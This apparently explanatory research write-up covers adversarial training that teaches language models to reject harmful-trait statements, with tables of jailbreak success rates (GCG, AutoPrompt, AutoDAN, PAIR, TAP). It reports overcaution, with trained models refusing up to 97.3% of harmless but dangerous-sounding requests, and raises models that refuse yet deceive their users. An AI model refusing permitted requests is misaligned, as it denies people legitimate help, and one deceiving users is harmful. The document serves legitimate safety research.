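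1. An algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model as likely as possible to give the wrong answer, such as agreeing that it takes advantage of people.
2. Training updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer even with δ added.

In symbols, the training looks for weights that minimize

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(right answer, given h + δ)

where ε limits the size of the change. The adversary resembles steering toward a bad trait, except that it looks for the most effective push for each statement instead of using one fixed vector. The procedure takes a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

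The table shows harmful-compliance rates before and after training. GCG and AutoPrompt search for strings of text that get past a model's refusals, AutoDAN adapts templates, and PAIR and TAP use another model to rephrase the request. The Llama results are from Le and colleagues, and the Mistral results are from Merzouk and colleagues.

| Type of request | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
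| Direct | 3% → 3% | 17% → 5% | 79% → 33% |
| GCG | 40% → 34% | 27% → 0% | 78% → 3% |
| AutoPrompt | 17% → 12% | 18% → 0% | 74% → 1% |
| AutoDAN | 7% → 6% | 12% → 0% | 81% → 1% |
| PAIR | 15% → 11% | 25% → 3% | 73% → 25% |
| TAP | 21% → 20% | 26% → 6% | 68% → 17% |

Training worked very well in Llama 3 and Mistral but did little in Llama 2. Merzouk and colleagues also reached nearly zero in Qwen3-8B on direct requests and most attacks.

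The models lost little on ordinary tests. Llama 3's score fell from 63.0% to 61.4% on MMLU, from 75.4% to 73.7% on grade-school math, and from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10 for conversation quality. These losses are larger than the worst case of 0.9% that Le and colleagues give in their introduction. Mistral's MMLU score stayed at 61%.

The drawback is clearer on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Le and colleagues report that their model refused 97.3% of these. They describe it as better calibrated than a model trained directly on refusals, which refused 99.6%, but both models are close to useless for such requests. In the later version, Qwen3-8B refused 66%, up from 53% before training.

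### Personality or stronger refusal?

These results could mean that a model's personality determines whether it helps with harm. Or the training could make the model more inclined to say no, since it usually teaches the model to answer "I do not agree with this statement", which is close to a refusal.

Reversing the answers should help separate the explanations. When Le and colleagues trained Llama 3 to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, its compliance under TAP rose from 26% to 38%, whereas normal training reduced it to 6%. This suggests that the content of the statements matters. But Merzouk and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, reversed answers, shuffled answers and statements about irrelevant traits such as artistic interests could all eventually bring compliance on direct requests down to 5%. These versions lost much more of their general ability, so they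 may have stopped giving harmful answers partly because the training had damaged them.

Both results could be true if Merzouk and colleagues trained for longer, which they may have done, since they continued until compliance was low. In that case, enough training of any kind would reduce harmful compliance, and the choice of traits would determine how much ability the model keeps.

Reversing all the answers at once is not the best test, because it combines agreeing with bad statements and disagreeing with good ones. Training on each combination separately would be more informative:

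| Statements | Trained answer | Harmful compliance if personality governs it | Harmful compliance if learning to say no governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad traits | Disagree | Falls | Falls |
| Good traits | Agree | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Good traits | Disagree | Rises | Falls |
| Bad traits | Agree | Rises | Stays the same or rises |

In the decisive version, researchers would train a model only to disagree with statements such as "I love to help others", so it would learn to say no while rejecting a good character. They should compare the versions at equal general ability so that they don't mistake a damaged model for a safe one.

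Merzouk and colleagues trained one version only to agree with good statements, and its harmful compliance fell about as far as with the standard method. This is evidence that learning to say no doesn't fully explain the drop, though this version lost more ability than the standard one. They also ruled out the possibility that the drop came from a sentence in the training prompt allowing the model to refuse. When they removed that sentence, the model still complied with only 4% of direct requests.

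The steering results in *Persona Non Grata* are hard to reconcile with the personality explanation. Steering a similar Llama model toward conscientiousness and agreeableness, two of the three traits that Le and colleagues trained in, made it comply with far more harmful requests. If those traits controlled harmful compliance, both steering and training should have reduced it. The most likely explanation is that the training strengthens refusal as well as changing how the model describes itself.

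Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction their training strengthens with the model's refusal direction. A high cosine similarity would suggest that the two overlap, but removing the refusal direction from the trained model would be a stronger test. If harmful compliance returned to its original level while the model still rejected the bad statements, its protection would come from refusal rather than its professed character. Testing the trained models for manipulation and lying would also help, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still deceive its user.
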